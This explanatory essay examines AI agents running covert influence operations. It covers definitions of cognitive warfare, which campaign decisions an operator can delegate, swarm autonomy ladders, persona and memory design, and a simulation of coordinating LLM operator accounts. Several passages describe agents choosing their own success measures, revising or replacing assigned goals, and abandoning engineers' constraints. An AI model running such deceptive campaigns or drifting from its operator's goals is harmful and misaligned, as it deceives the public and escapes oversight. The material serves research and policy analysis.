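# AI influence operations that set their own success criteria and choose their own narratives

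## Influence operations, cognitive warfare and AI agents

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, usually on behalf of a hidden sponsor. States run the best-documented operations, but political parties, companies and contractors run them too. The audience can be a whole electorate or a dozen officials, and the aim can be specific, such as defeating a treaty, or broad, such as making a population tired of an alliance. For most of the history of influence operations, people did all the work of choosing the aim and narratives, writing and placing the material, and judging the results. Software took over much of the distribution in the 2010s and some of the writing in the 2020s. By 2026 an AI system could, at least in principle, also choose the aim and narratives and judge the results, starting from a single broad instruction.

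### The basic vocabulary

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false material that someone passes on in good faith. A planted story turns from disinformation into misinformation once ordinary users believe it and repeat it, even if the wording stays the same. An influence operation can work without either if its operators choose true material, such as a genuine leaked document or an accurate crime report, for its effect and promote it heavily enough. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, makes this point about Chinese messaging aimed at Taiwan, arguing that factual content can still mislead when emotional framing and algorithmic amplification make a view seem more common, or an outcome more inevitable, than it is.

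Institutions that have to act against such campaigns therefore tend to define them by conduct. The European Union's diplomatic service uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for a pattern of intentional, coordinated manipulation that threatens a society's values, procedures or political processes and is mostly legal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks of accounts that work together under false identities, which it calls "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Because this rule concerns deception about who is speaking rather than content, it can apply to a network that posts only accurate news, and it does not cover real people who post nonsense under their own names.

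A narrative is a story that links events, causes and blame, such as "The alliance drags us into other people's wars." A complaint about fuel prices, a photograph of a military funeral and a joke about a foreign minister can all express this narrative without stating it. Choosing a narrative is a separate task from writing messages that express it, and a machine may write a thousand messages while a person still chooses the narrative.

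A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can follow instructions, answer questions and write in whatever style the user asks for. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal. It can look something up, act through another program, read the result and choose the next step. Many developers run their models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. Once someone runs it on their own machines, its developer cannot see or stop what they do with it.

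### Competing definitions of cognitive warfare

Military writers call much of this activity cognitive warfare. The term broadly means hostile action aimed at how people perceive, reason and decide, as well as at what they believe, but there is little agreement on its definition beyond that.

The French officer François du Cluzel gave an early and much-quoted account of cognitive warfare. His study for NATO's Innovation Hub (du Cluzel, 2021) has section headings such as "Hacking the individual" and "Trust is the target". He defines cognitive warfare as "the art of using technologies to alter the cognition of human targets", usually without their knowledge or consent (quoted in *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"*, Small Wars Journal, 2025). In his account, psychological warfare aims to change what an audience thinks, while cognitive warfare aims to shape how it reasons and therefore how it behaves.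 The NATO general Paolo Ruggiero made the same distinction, saying that the goal is to affect how individuals think rather than what they think.

The contrast between changing a person's beliefs and changing how she reasons can be hard to apply. Persuading a voter that one minister lied changes a belief. Persuading her to assume that every official statement is a lie seems to change her reasoning, because it affects how she will treat later evidence. But a general distrust of officials is also a belief, and enough stories about lying ministers might well produce it.

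NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) uses a broader definition, which covers activities that influence, protect or disrupt the cognition of individuals, groups or populations, coordinated with other instruments of power, to gain an advantage over an adversary. Because the definition includes protection, a course that teaches one's own soldiers to recognise manipulation would count. A later *Small Wars Journal* article reports that NATO approved a formal Cognitive Warfare Concept in 2025. Krewson, the concept's architect, extends the target to "human and machine cognition" and treats psychological operations as one of several capabilities within cognitive warfare.

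Chinese military authors write about "cognitive domain operations". They began discussing a cognitive domain as early as 2002, and their writing on it increased steeply from 2014. Three of them, cited in translation in the *Small Wars Journal* assessment, describe operations that treat the brain as the main combat space and use fear, anxiety and suspicion to weaken the enemy's will to fight and make its decision-makers doubt themselves. The idea exists alongside the People's Liberation Army's older "Three Warfares": public opinion warfare, psychological warfare, and legal warfare, which seeks support through domestic and international law. Some Chinese authors also count improving their own troops' mental performance, for instance through neurofeedback, as part of cognitive domain operations. Russian writers rarely use the term. Their nearest equivalent is reflexive control, which means giving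 an opponent motives and grounds that lead him to make, apparently of his own accord, a decision that harms him.

*Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) offers a more formal definition. It starts from the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described decision-making as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The paper defines cognitive warfare as "a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making", in which each side seeks an advantage by shaping or disrupting perception, interpretation, judgement and action. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Department of War to propose a systematic definition of the term.

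In this framework, the attacker can interfere at every stage of the loop. At the observing stage, a flood of material or a selective leak affects what the target notices and finds credible. At the orienting stage, framing and appeals to identity bias the target's interpretation. The attacker can then try to make the target hesitate or grow overconfident, and finally act too early, wrongly or not at all. Some effects appear within minutes to days, while others build up over weeks to years as people change whom they trust and what they consider legitimate. These slow changes make the next sudden attack more likely to work.

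Rushing and colleagues illustrate this with an invented country, Norland, whose government is negotiating an agreement to give allied forces access to bases. A real but ambiguous logistics incident opens a 72-hour window. The attacker wants commanders and ministers to be slow or mistaken in deciding whether to halt convoys, impose curfews, publicly name a culprit and keep to the ratification timetable. The people assessing the attack use decision times from command logs, incident reports and some coarse polling, because counts of posts and shares would measure only circulation. The example shows how an analyst would use the framework, but it is fictional and so is not evidence that such attacks succeed.

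### Whether the term adds anything to "psychological operations"

"Psychological operations" is the older military term for conveying selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, reasoning and behaviour. Krewson describes two episodes from the war in Syria that are enough to test whether "cognitive warfare" covers anything the older term does not.

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed civilians in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the evidence pointed to the Assad government. Russian media outlets, diplomats and proxy influencers, backed by botnets and troll farms, asked whether the attack was a false flag or the footage staged. According to Krewson, the resulting doubt helped stall the American response, and the United States then dropped its planned strikes and accepted a Russian-brokered deal. It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed, because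 the British parliament voted against military action that same month and the public mistrust left by the Iraq war, which Krewson says the narratives exploited, already existed.

Both terms fit this case because someone sent messages to foreign audiences to change their beliefs and thereby change a government's decision. "Cognitive warfare" puts more emphasis on the decision in Washington, but any competent planner of psychological operations would have had that decision in mind too.

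According to Krewson, Russia had added electronic and cyber tools by 2015. It spoofed communications, jammed drones' video feeds and disrupted surveillance so that commanders could not act decisively. These tactics do not fit the older term, because they aim to deprive commanders of information, not to persuade them of anything. They do fit the definition of Rushing and colleagues, because the commander observes less and decides later. "Electronic warfare" already covers jamming, but the new term groups tactics by effect. It covers both a rumour and a jammed video feed because both delay a decision, and a military staff may find that grouping useful.

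Even this gain depends on the definition used. Žilinčík (2026), in *Cognitive warfare*, takes the mainstream meaning to be non-violent, technologically enabled disruption of an adversary's society, and sets aside the literature on commanders' performance. That definition again excludes the jamming.

The *Small Wars Journal* assessment takes a middle position. It finds no common understanding of cognitive warfare and doubts that du Cluzel's separation of it from psychological operations is valid or valuable. It still prefers "cognitive" to broad words such as "information" or "influence", because "cognitive" directs attention to the target and the desired effect. It is less favourable to "warfare" and considers the Chinese terminology better. It concedes that if adversaries aimed only to manipulate domestic audiences, there would be a strong case that "warfare" over-militarises the problem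 and distorts the search for solutions. It keeps the concept because China and Russia also seek to target political and military command.

A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal proposes replacing the term "cognitive warfare" with "cognitive aggression", arguing that "warfare" implies that both attacker and target know what is happening, whereas most of these attempts at influence work without the target's awareness.

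Žilinčík has a more basic objection to the term "cognitive warfare". The strategic theory he relies on holds that war requires violence from both sides, so a campaign of posts and videos is not war, however hostile it is. He also complains that the literature confuses an operation's tools with its effects and with the place where it happens. NATO's slogan that the brain is both target and weapon is a fair example. He would instead call such campaigns attempted subversion and specify the emotion involved, such as fear-based, anger-based or hatred-based. He also draws on the science of emotion to point out that writers on cognitive warfare seldom explain how a changed thought becomes a changed action, and this point holds whether or not one accepts his terms. People may, for example, come to think differently about their government but still vote as they did before.

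Giordano (2026), who has worked on NATO's studies of cognitive warfare since 2018, disagrees. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, he argues that it is more than "PSYOPS with better tools". In his view, the target has grown from particular audiences and messages to whole networks of trust, the contest continues in peacetime, and effects should be measured by lasting changes in outlook and behaviour. He also includes technologies that act directly on the nervous system, which would fall outside any definition of psychological operations but have little to do with accounts that post text.

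Rushing and colleagues distinguish cognitive warfare from psychological operations on a different ground. They say psychological operations are mostly one-way, while cognitive warfare is a contest in which both sides adapt. This seems to describe poorly run psychological operations more than the concept itself. Their own comparison lists surveys and indicators of compliance among the measures psychological operations use, and a team that surveys its audience and then rewrites its leaflets is already adapting.

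When an operation tries to influence a public through accounts, posts and conversations, calling it "cognitive warfare" adds little beyond emphasis, and "influence operation" is plainer. The definitions still matter because they imply different tests of whether an operation has worked. For the Chinese authors, it works if the enemy's will weakens. Rushing and colleagues would look for slower or worse decisions, Giordano for lasting changes in outlook, and Žilinčík for changed behaviour. An operator who orders a system to weaken support for an alliance has not chosen which of these tests to use.

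### From troll farms to language models

Covert influence used to be slow. The Soviet story that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus first appeared in 1983, as an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper, and took several years to spread around the world. Social media made such operations much faster, but they still needed a lot of labour. The best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, paid hundreds of people to run online operations, many of whom posed as Americans. According to the US indictment of February 2018, the organisation also tracked the size of its audiences and the likes, comments and reposts on its material. People wrote the posts and chose which measures to track.

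Staff usually did the writing, and scripted bots amplified it. A scripted bot is an account controlled by a simple program with fixed rules, such as reposting whatever certain accounts publish or posting prepared sentences at set times. One operator could run a great many bots, so they were good for making a topic look popular, but they repeated themselves and could not hold a conversation.

In 2018, researchers from China's psychological warfare unit, quoted in the *Small Wars Journal* assessment, called for faster work on technology for releasing propaganda on social platforms in real time, on synthetic voices, and on large-scale analysis of internet users' emotions. By 2022, a pro-Chinese operation was using video of newscasters who did not exist. Language models made it possible to produce fluent text on any subject at almost no cost. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held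 back the full version for several months, partly out of concern that people would use it to generate deceptive text.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023, is an early forecast that later work often returns to. Josh Goldstein and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote it, drawing on a workshop they held in 2021 with specialists in disinformation and machine learning. They argued that if a model can write passable propaganda, costs fall, so groups that could never have paid for a troll farm can run campaigns, and firms that sell influence can do more with fewer staff. Campaigns can grow larger, and tactics that were once too expensive, such as talking to targets one at a time, become practical. The text might also become more persuasive, since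 a model can write in the idiom of a community that the operators do not know well, and harder to spot, since a thousand posts no longer need to share the same sentences.

Goldstein and colleagues said they did not know how much propagandists would invest in the technology, how soon easy-to-use tools would become public, or whether norms against such use would take hold. They looked for remedies at four points: the building of a model, access to it, the spread of its output, and the formation of beliefs in the reader. They expected no single remedy to be enough. Their work was a forecast and did not measure effects. It mostly concerned the use of models to write propaganda, with a person still setting the purpose and choosing the narrative.

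AI agents make that assumption less safe. Krewson, citing New York Times reporting on leaked documents, describes a Chinese company whose system recommended narratives for use in Taiwan's 2024 elections, a step beyond drafting posts. Giordano expects AI to adjust narratives in real time and across channels. Other researchers warn of malicious AI swarms, which are groups of coordinated agents that keep the same identities over time and adapt to the responses.

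In a troll farm, a manager could say what the staff were trying to achieve, which numbers counted and which stories to tell. With scripted bots, whoever wrote the rules fixed all of this in advance. An AI agent's operator may supply only a broad objective, which names a desired end but leaves open the audience, the narrative, the intermediate goals and the success criterion (the test of whether the operation is working). Either the operator or the system must then decide what counts as success and what to say to achieve it before the first post goes out, and those decisions may change a month later.

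## Which decisions an operator can hand to a system

Suppose a government wants a neighbouring country to leave a defence pact, and the neighbour's parliament will vote next year on renewing its membership. The government has an AI system that can write posts, run accounts and read the replies. An official tells it to "weaken support for the defence pact." People often give AI agents instructions this loose. The official has made one decision, but a person or the system must make at least seven more for the campaign to run.

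| Decision | What it settles in the pact campaign |
|---|---|
| Final end | That support for the pact should fall |
| Intermediate objectives | What has to change first, such as whether people expect the allies to keep their promises |
| Audience | The whole electorate, the parents of conscripts, or a single parliamentary committee |
| Narrative | Whether the pact is a waste of money, a danger or a humiliation |
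| Message | The wording, language and format of each post |
| Timing | Whether to start now or wait for the budget debate |
| Success criterion | Which observations would show that the campaign is working |
| When to stop | The date, result or danger sign that ends the campaign |

The official's order is a broad objective. At the opposite extreme, an order to publish forty prepared messages in three named forums on Monday morning leaves the system almost nothing to decide. Someone who reads only the posts sees the results of just a few of these decisions. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-enabled influence campaigns, studies the whole life cycle of a campaign for a similar reason.

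The government probably cares little about its neighbour's opinions for their own sake, so even the final end in the official's order is only an intermediate objective in its own plan. The government may want to keep foreign troops away from its border, and the official assumes that falling support for the pact will achieve this. But parliaments sometimes ratify unpopular treaties, so the system could do exactly as he asked and still fail the government. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes agents that break a complex objective into parts and delegate them. An agent inside the system that receives one part may similarly treat it as the whole assignment.

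### Delegating each decision separately

An operator can delegate any one of these decisions and keep the rest. A troll farm that asks a chatbot for ten versions of a complaint has delegated the message. Advertisers have long written their own advertisements and let a platform's software choose who sees them, which delegates the audience. The Chinese company in Krewson's account went further up the list by having its system recommend narratives. Staff who wrote every post themselves but asked a model each week whether the campaign was working, without telling it what evidence to look for, would have delegated only the success criterion.

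The decision to stop a campaign is easy to overlook. A simple program can end one on a fixed date, but it is much harder to judge whether a campaign has achieved enough or has become too dangerous to continue. That judgment depends on the success criterion.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a software project in which the author delegated nearly every decision below the level of purpose to a model. The model had standing permission to pursue the project's goal by any means the method's constraints allowed. For each decision, it had to fill in a template with its options, recommendation, rationale, confidence and a "falsifier", something that would show the decision to be wrong. Within a few hours it had produced the initial architecture. The author specified no part of the implementation but kept oversight of purpose and trade-offs. A government could run the pact campaign in the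 same way, leaving audiences and narratives to the system while insisting that it accept slower progress rather than a higher risk of exposure. The government would have to know beforehand which trade-offs it cared about.

Delegation also comes in degrees. A system can recommend a choice, make one that a person must approve, or decide alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's remaining role, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. As an example, it describes how an agent with the same capability could handle one request at each level, using a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Fluent, well-aimed posts therefore reveal little about how much the operator delegated, since a person may have approved every one.

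Operators can delegate decisions without meaning to. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) discusses what may be delegated to an AI system, with how much authority and oversight, and how people get control back. It argues that these decisions belong in a system's stated requirements, but that current practice buries them in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime settings. Its examples are an agent that coordinates hospital discharges and one that reviews code, but the official in the pact example has the same problem. He never decided to let the system choose its own success criterion, but he didn't give it one.

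If the operator doesn't choose a success criterion, the system may not choose one either. If the programmer who built it made a count of shares its only source of feedback, the programmer has in effect chosen the measure, perhaps without thinking about it. An investigator who wants to know where a criterion came from has to examine the software as well as the operator's instructions.

### The swarm definition and the four-level ladder

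Researchers have tried to rank influence systems by how much of this work people still do. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) distinguishes three modes. In manual use, people direct all the writing. In the semi-autonomous mode, agents react to trends and hashtags while people decide on targets and tactics. A fully autonomous system would generate content, respond and adapt in a continuous loop, favouring the narratives and personas that had worked best. The paper predicts the semi-autonomous mode in the near term and full autonomy in the medium term.

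A more detailed scheme comes from work on malicious AI swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines such a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memory, and that coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

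*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea testable. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a coordinated system of several AI-enabled agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared or mutually relevant information, adapt to feedback, and jointly pursue an influence objective with some operational autonomy. This definition weakens the earlier requirement of minimal oversight and drops the ability to work across platforms. The paper treats the properties as matters of degree along five dimensions: multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency. Collective agency means that the system can divide tasks, revise tactics and shift effort with less continuous human direction than a conventional operation needs.

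Under this definition, a large volume of AI-written political text is not a swarm, and neither is a set of accounts that reposts central messages on a fixed schedule. People who use generative AI to run many accounts may be conducting an AI-assisted operation but not a swarm. The paper also warns against treating coordination as autonomy, or varied wording as a sign of reasoning towards a goal.

Its ladder has four levels:

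1. AI-assisted content production, in which people use models to write, translate, summarise or vary messages.
2. Coordinated synthetic personas, in which accounts keep distinct identities and spread aligned content, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning, in which agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
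4. Goal-revising malicious swarms, in which agents also change intermediate objectives, redistribute tasks and sustain the campaign through feedback loops.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe swarms that revise their own goals as speculative. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers describe and measure agents, similarly notes that taxonomies include fully autonomous agents although none are yet in operation.

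A scheduled botnet that posts human-written sentences is not on this ladder because it uses no generative model. A troll farm whose staff draft posts with a chatbot is doing AI-assisted content production. If the staff use the chatbot to maintain distinct characters for months, the operation moves up to coordinated personas.

An engagement optimiser, a program that tries variants of a message and keeps those that draw the most reaction, is harder to classify. If it steers many accounts that change their messages and targets in response, it counts as adaptive campaigning. A program that tests headlines for a single page may adapt just as quickly, but it is not a swarm because it has only one agent. In both cases, the people who built the program have already chosen engagement as the measure of success.

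The pact system reaches the top level if it changes its intermediate objectives during the campaign. It might start by trying to make the pact look expensive, find that nobody reacts to the cost, and switch to raising doubts about whether the allies would really come. If it instead chose the cost objective on the first day and kept it until the vote, it would count only as adaptive, even though it had made the same kind of choice as a goal-revising system. The ladder classifies systems by whether they revise their objectives, regardless of who first chose them.

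The levels do not mention the success criterion either. A campaign can count as adaptive whether the government judges it by its own opinion poll or the system running it judges it by a measure the system picked. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also say that a system need not revise its goals to qualify as a swarm. The number of agents in a system therefore does not determine how much it decides. A thousand coordinated agents could serve an objective and a measure that people fixed at the start, while a single agent could choose both.

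### What "its own conception of success" could mean

In the most modest sense, a system sets its own success criteria when it chooses how to measure progress toward a goal that someone else has set. The official wants support to fall, and the system decides how to measure it. It could use polls, the tone of comments under news stories, or the number of members of parliament who have promised to vote against renewal. These measures can give different results. Hostile comments might double while the polls stay flat, because the same few thousand people are commenting more often. A system that tracked comments would then record progress that a system tracking polls would not.

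A system might also choose intermediate goals. It could conclude that most citizens back the pact because they expect the allies to defend them, and set out to weaken that expectation. Another system given the same order might try to get a small party to make membership an election issue. Both would be obeying the official, but their campaigns would target different people, and he might have approved one and forbidden the other. Systems that revise their goals make this kind of choice repeatedly.

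In the most drastic case, a system replaces the goal it was given. The pact system would stop trying to weaken support for the pact and pursue another goal, such as gaining as many followers as possible for its accounts, even if those followers liked the pact.

Influence operations of this kind are possible if a system can choose measures and narratives for an end the operator gives it. A system that chooses the measure sets its own success criterion, in the sense that nobody else set it. If it also chooses intermediate ends, the consequences are larger, because it then judges its work against goals the operator never stated. None of this requires the system to replace the end it was given, so the possibility is worth taking seriously even if AI systems are very unlikely to abandon their instructions. Any agent with a vague task has to make some of these choices. For example, an agent asked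 to "improve" a report must decide what would count as an improvement before editing it.

Still, a badly chosen measure can be hard to tell from a new goal. Suppose the pact system uses replies as a proxy for weaker support for the pact. After six months it still keeps whatever draws replies, although every poll shows support rising. Its notes may still list weaker support as the goal. One way to find out is to show it the polls. If it changes course, it was pursuing the official's goal but measuring progress badly. If it understands what the polls imply and carries on anyway, then for practical purposes its goal is now replies.

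### The objection that machines only execute processes

People debating autonomous weapons have long disagreed about whether a machine can have goals of its own. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, start from the usual definition, on which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without human intervention. They find this too broad because it covers landmines and, read literally, combat dogs and soldiers.

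Other definitions require a higher ability. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-30.2*, a 2017 doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among courses of action to bring about a desired state. It does not depend on human oversight, though a person may still be watching. The ministry added that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, if at all, and that Britain had no intention of developing them.

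Lundgren and Wood think this strict definition served a political purpose, because it let the ministry reject autonomous weapons while defining them as something nobody possessed. The ministry has since replaced the document with a less strict one.

A scheduled botnet fits the ministry's description of an automated system well. The pact system fits the description of an autonomous one, at least from the outside, because it takes a statement of intent and works out what to do. In 2017 this seemed remote for weapons, but people now routinely give language models a general intention to act on. Someone could object that a language model does not truly understand the intention. People can test whether it acts appropriately on the intention in new situations, but if understanding means something more than that, the doctrine gives no way to tell whether any machine has it.

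Lundgren and Wood propose defining an autonomous system as a machine-based system that, once activated and if working properly, can identify and pursue processes without human input at the time, to further a broader goal, task or mission set by a human deployer. This is a base definition, which people can make more precise as needed by stating how autonomous the system is and in which functions.

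They separate the functions using the military breakdown of a strike into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. A weapon that tracks by itself a target a person has already identified worries them much less than one that finds its own targets. They also think that full autonomy in engaging and assessing raises concerns that the other functions do not. Assessing a strike means checking whether it worked, which people can often do from a photograph of the bridge. Support for a treaty can't be measured that way, so in the pact campaign the system cannot assess anything until someone has chosen a success criterion.

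Describing influence systems function by function avoids much of the argument about whether they are "really" autonomous. An analyst could report that the government set the final goal, that a person approves each new intermediate objective, and that the system chooses audiences, narratives and measures of success on its own. This gives more information than a single level on an autonomy scale.

Lundgren and Wood also consider it settled that machines never make decisions in a sense that matters to philosophy, ethics or law, and that they only "execute processes", although at one point they add "so far". In their view, agency involves being able to take responsibility for genuine choices. This could be used to argue that a system cannot have its own conception of success, because that would require regarding something as worth achieving, and a thing that only executes processes does not do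 that. On this view, when the pact system "chooses" polls over comments, its training, its software and its order have simply produced that result.

The functional reply accepts all of this but uses the word "conception" in a weaker sense. A success criterion is whatever test governs what the system does next, and it is the system's own if neither the operator nor the builder specified it. A thermostat has no opinion about comfort, but it still makes sense to ask who or what set it to twenty degrees. The installer may have entered the number himself, or he may have left it to a program that sets the temperature based on when people open the windows, and a tenant who is cold needs to know which.

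Lundgren and Wood have little reason to reject this reply. One detail they would add to a definition is whether a system can modify its own programming, approaches or goals, and "goals" there cannot mean something that only a free agent could have. They also cite an engineering account on which autonomy is always relative to certain goals, and every autonomous system has goals and a control mechanism for achieving them. Their base definition has an odd consequence for the pact example. It requires a system's processes to further a goal that a human set, so a system that replaced that goal would count as a malfunctioning autonomous system.

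The objection is stronger when the question is who is to blame. If the pact system chooses a narrative that leads to attacks on a minority, the official cannot excuse himself by saying that the system decided. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people who use such systems to extend their own will can keep both control and responsibility. This is easier to accept for a specific order than for a broad objective, which gives the system less of the official's will to extend because he never had a view about whom the campaign should blame. He still seems responsible, like someone who hires a fixer and asks not to hear the details.

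### Whether the legal argument about weapons carries over

Under a 2022 definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change its "transition rules", the rules for getting from one state to the next. Lundgren and Wood criticise this definition, arguing that two articles in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions would make it unlawful for any state to deploy a weapon with this kind of self-direction.

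Article 36 obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. If the weapon can rewrite itself, soldiers may end up using a different version from the one that was reviewed. Article 51 prohibits attacks by methods that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Lundgren and Wood think a self-modifying weapon could fall into this category because it is unpredictable. They conclude that the definition is bad, because it makes every autonomous weapon illegal before the debate has begun. But they think a narrower term for weapons that learn or reprogram themselves in use would be useful, so that states can ban those in advance.

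In its broadest form, the argument is too broad because it also applies to guided missiles, which governments do approve. A guided missile changes its internal state whenever it updates its estimate of where the target is. The argument works better against weapons that change their own rules or goals.

It is less clear that any of this applies to the pact system. Lundgren and Wood treat information and cognitive warfare as an optional addition to their definition, so each user of the definition can decide whether to include it. Their own remarks give support to both choices. They object that the usual definition puts a missile-armed drone in the same class as a chatbot that picks out users and posts to them. But they also fault Taddeo and Blanchard for limiting autonomous weapons to those that use kinetic force, since highly targeted cognitive warfare can be significant in a modern military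 operation.

US policy offers little guidance. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), applies to lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic force, and a campaign of posts is hard to describe as force of any kind. The version it replaced, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), expressly excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

The part of the argument that rests on indiscriminate attacks does not apply to the pact campaign, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence and the campaign involves none. If the posts did count as an attack, the campaign would be aimed at civilians from its first message, and the law would forbid it whether or not the system ever revised a goal.

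In wartime, the duty to review new weapons might also apply to influence systems, since Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare". Article 51 forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A government at war could have lawyers review a system that argues only about the cost of an alliance, and the system could later switch to threats if they proved more effective. Its ability to revise intermediate objectives would then matter legally, for much the same reason that Lundgren and Wood give about weapons.

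The practical difficulty remains in peacetime, whatever the law requires. A test before launch shows how a system behaves with the objectives it has at the time, and becomes a poor guide once the system adopts others. The plan stored in the model's memory can change while its parameters stay the same, so a reviewer who checked only the software would find no difference. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also raise the possibility that groups of agents could develop their own norms and abandon the constraints engineers gave them.

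A government running a covert campaign against a neighbour is unlikely to submit it to outside review, so any limit on what it delegates will probably come from its own interests. It may not want a campaign about a treaty to bring down a minister it finds useful, or to frighten the neighbour into calling up its reserves. To prevent such effects, an official would have to approve new intermediate objectives before the system acts on them, which takes time and leaves a record of what he approved.

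## How an autonomous influence operation would run

The official's order to weaken support for the defence pact specifies no posts, accounts or dates, so the system has to assess the situation, make a plan, assign roles to its accounts, publish posts and hold conversations, watch the reactions, judge whether the campaign is working and change what isn't. It then repeats the cycle using what it has learned. Troll farm staff follow much the same cycle. Two research teams have let language-model agents run much of it inside simulated social networks, which gives some direct evidence of what such agents can do when nobody chooses their individual actions.

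### One turn of the cycle

The system first gathers information on what people in the neighbouring country already say about the pact, who says it, and which events are coming up. It uses this and the official's order to form a plan that names an audience, a narrative and a first goal. Suppose it chooses the parents of conscripts as the audience, and the claim that the allies would not send troops if war came as the narrative.

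It then assigns each account a persona, an invented identity that the account keeps over time, with a biography, a writing style and a set of opinions. One persona may be a mother whose son is about to start military service, and another a retired sergeant who distrusts allied promises. The accounts also have different roles, with some raising a subject and others replying to it or passing it on.

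Publishing is the part that outsiders see, and it is fairly easy for a language model. Conversation is harder because the model has to stay consistent. If a reader asks the sergeant where he served, the answer has to fit all of the account's earlier posts and replies.

Next the system observes reactions, but only those that leave a trace it can read. It would miss a father who sees the sergeant's post and quietly changes his mind a week later. The system then evaluates its observations against the success criterion and revises the operation in response. It may change only the wording, or it may target pensioners instead of the parents. It may also replace its intermediate objective, which would put it on the top level of the four-level ladder.

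CounterCloud was an early demonstration of part of this cycle. A developer using the name Nea Paw built it in 2023. By the developer's account, it read articles online, picked some to answer, and wrote rebuttals under the names of invented journalists. The developer kept it off the open internet, so it could not observe an audience or revise its work in response.

### Memory, planning, evaluation and human control

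Memory keeps a persona consistent. A language model has no record of last month's conversation unless another part of the system stores it and supplies it again, so without memory the persona of the conscript's mother could later say she has no children. Memory also stores what the campaign has already tried and how it went.

Planning lets an operation order its steps and take actions now that will only be useful later. The sergeant may need to become a familiar voice among parents before they take his views on the pact seriously. An engagement optimiser can improve without a plan, but it can't accept a poor result this week to get a better one in the autumn.

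Without evaluation, the system could only guess at what to revise. Errors in evaluation can also do the most damage, because the system stores the result and bases its next plan on it. If it mistakes many sarcastic replies for agreement, it will give the parents more of what they were mocking and record this as progress.

A person could step in at any point in the cycle, but some points require much more work than others. Someone can approve every post from ten accounts but would struggle to do so for a thousand. There are far fewer plans than posts, so a person who reads each new plan controls more of the campaign with less work. Checking the system's evaluation requires information from outside the system, such as the government's own poll. An official who reads only the system's weekly summary can judge the campaign only by the measures the system reports.

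The design of *IO Factory* shows this difference in workload. A manager component sends guidance to the accounts, and an automatic check compares every action they propose with the experiment's rules before it takes effect. An operator who copied this design could have a person review either the manager's guidance or the proposed actions. Someone reviewing the guidance would have a manageable number of decisions, while someone reviewing the actions would have to check every post, reply and share.

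### The University of Southern California experiment

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a small imitation of X to test how much the accounts in an influence operation would coordinate if nobody told them what to do next. Luca Luceri's group at the University of Southern California carried out the work with researchers in Naples and at Northwestern, and they presented it at The Web Conference in April 2026.

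The main simulation had 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten were operators and forty were ordinary users, whose profiles the researchers took from real Twitter users in a dataset on the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. Over 50 steps, the agents saw a feed and could post, reply, share, follow others or stay silent. The operators had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes the candidate as fictitious.

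The researchers ran the simulation ten times under each of three conditions. In the goal-only condition, the operators knew the aim but not who else was working toward it. In the known-teammates condition, each also had the names of the other nine. The strategy-meeting condition added a private discussion every five steps, in which the operators read summaries of how their posts had performed and each made three recommendations. A separate coordinating agent counted the recommendations and sent back the five most popular as the joint strategy.

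| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Strategy meetings | Ordinary users, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | – |
| Density of links within the group | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Reciprocity of those links | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
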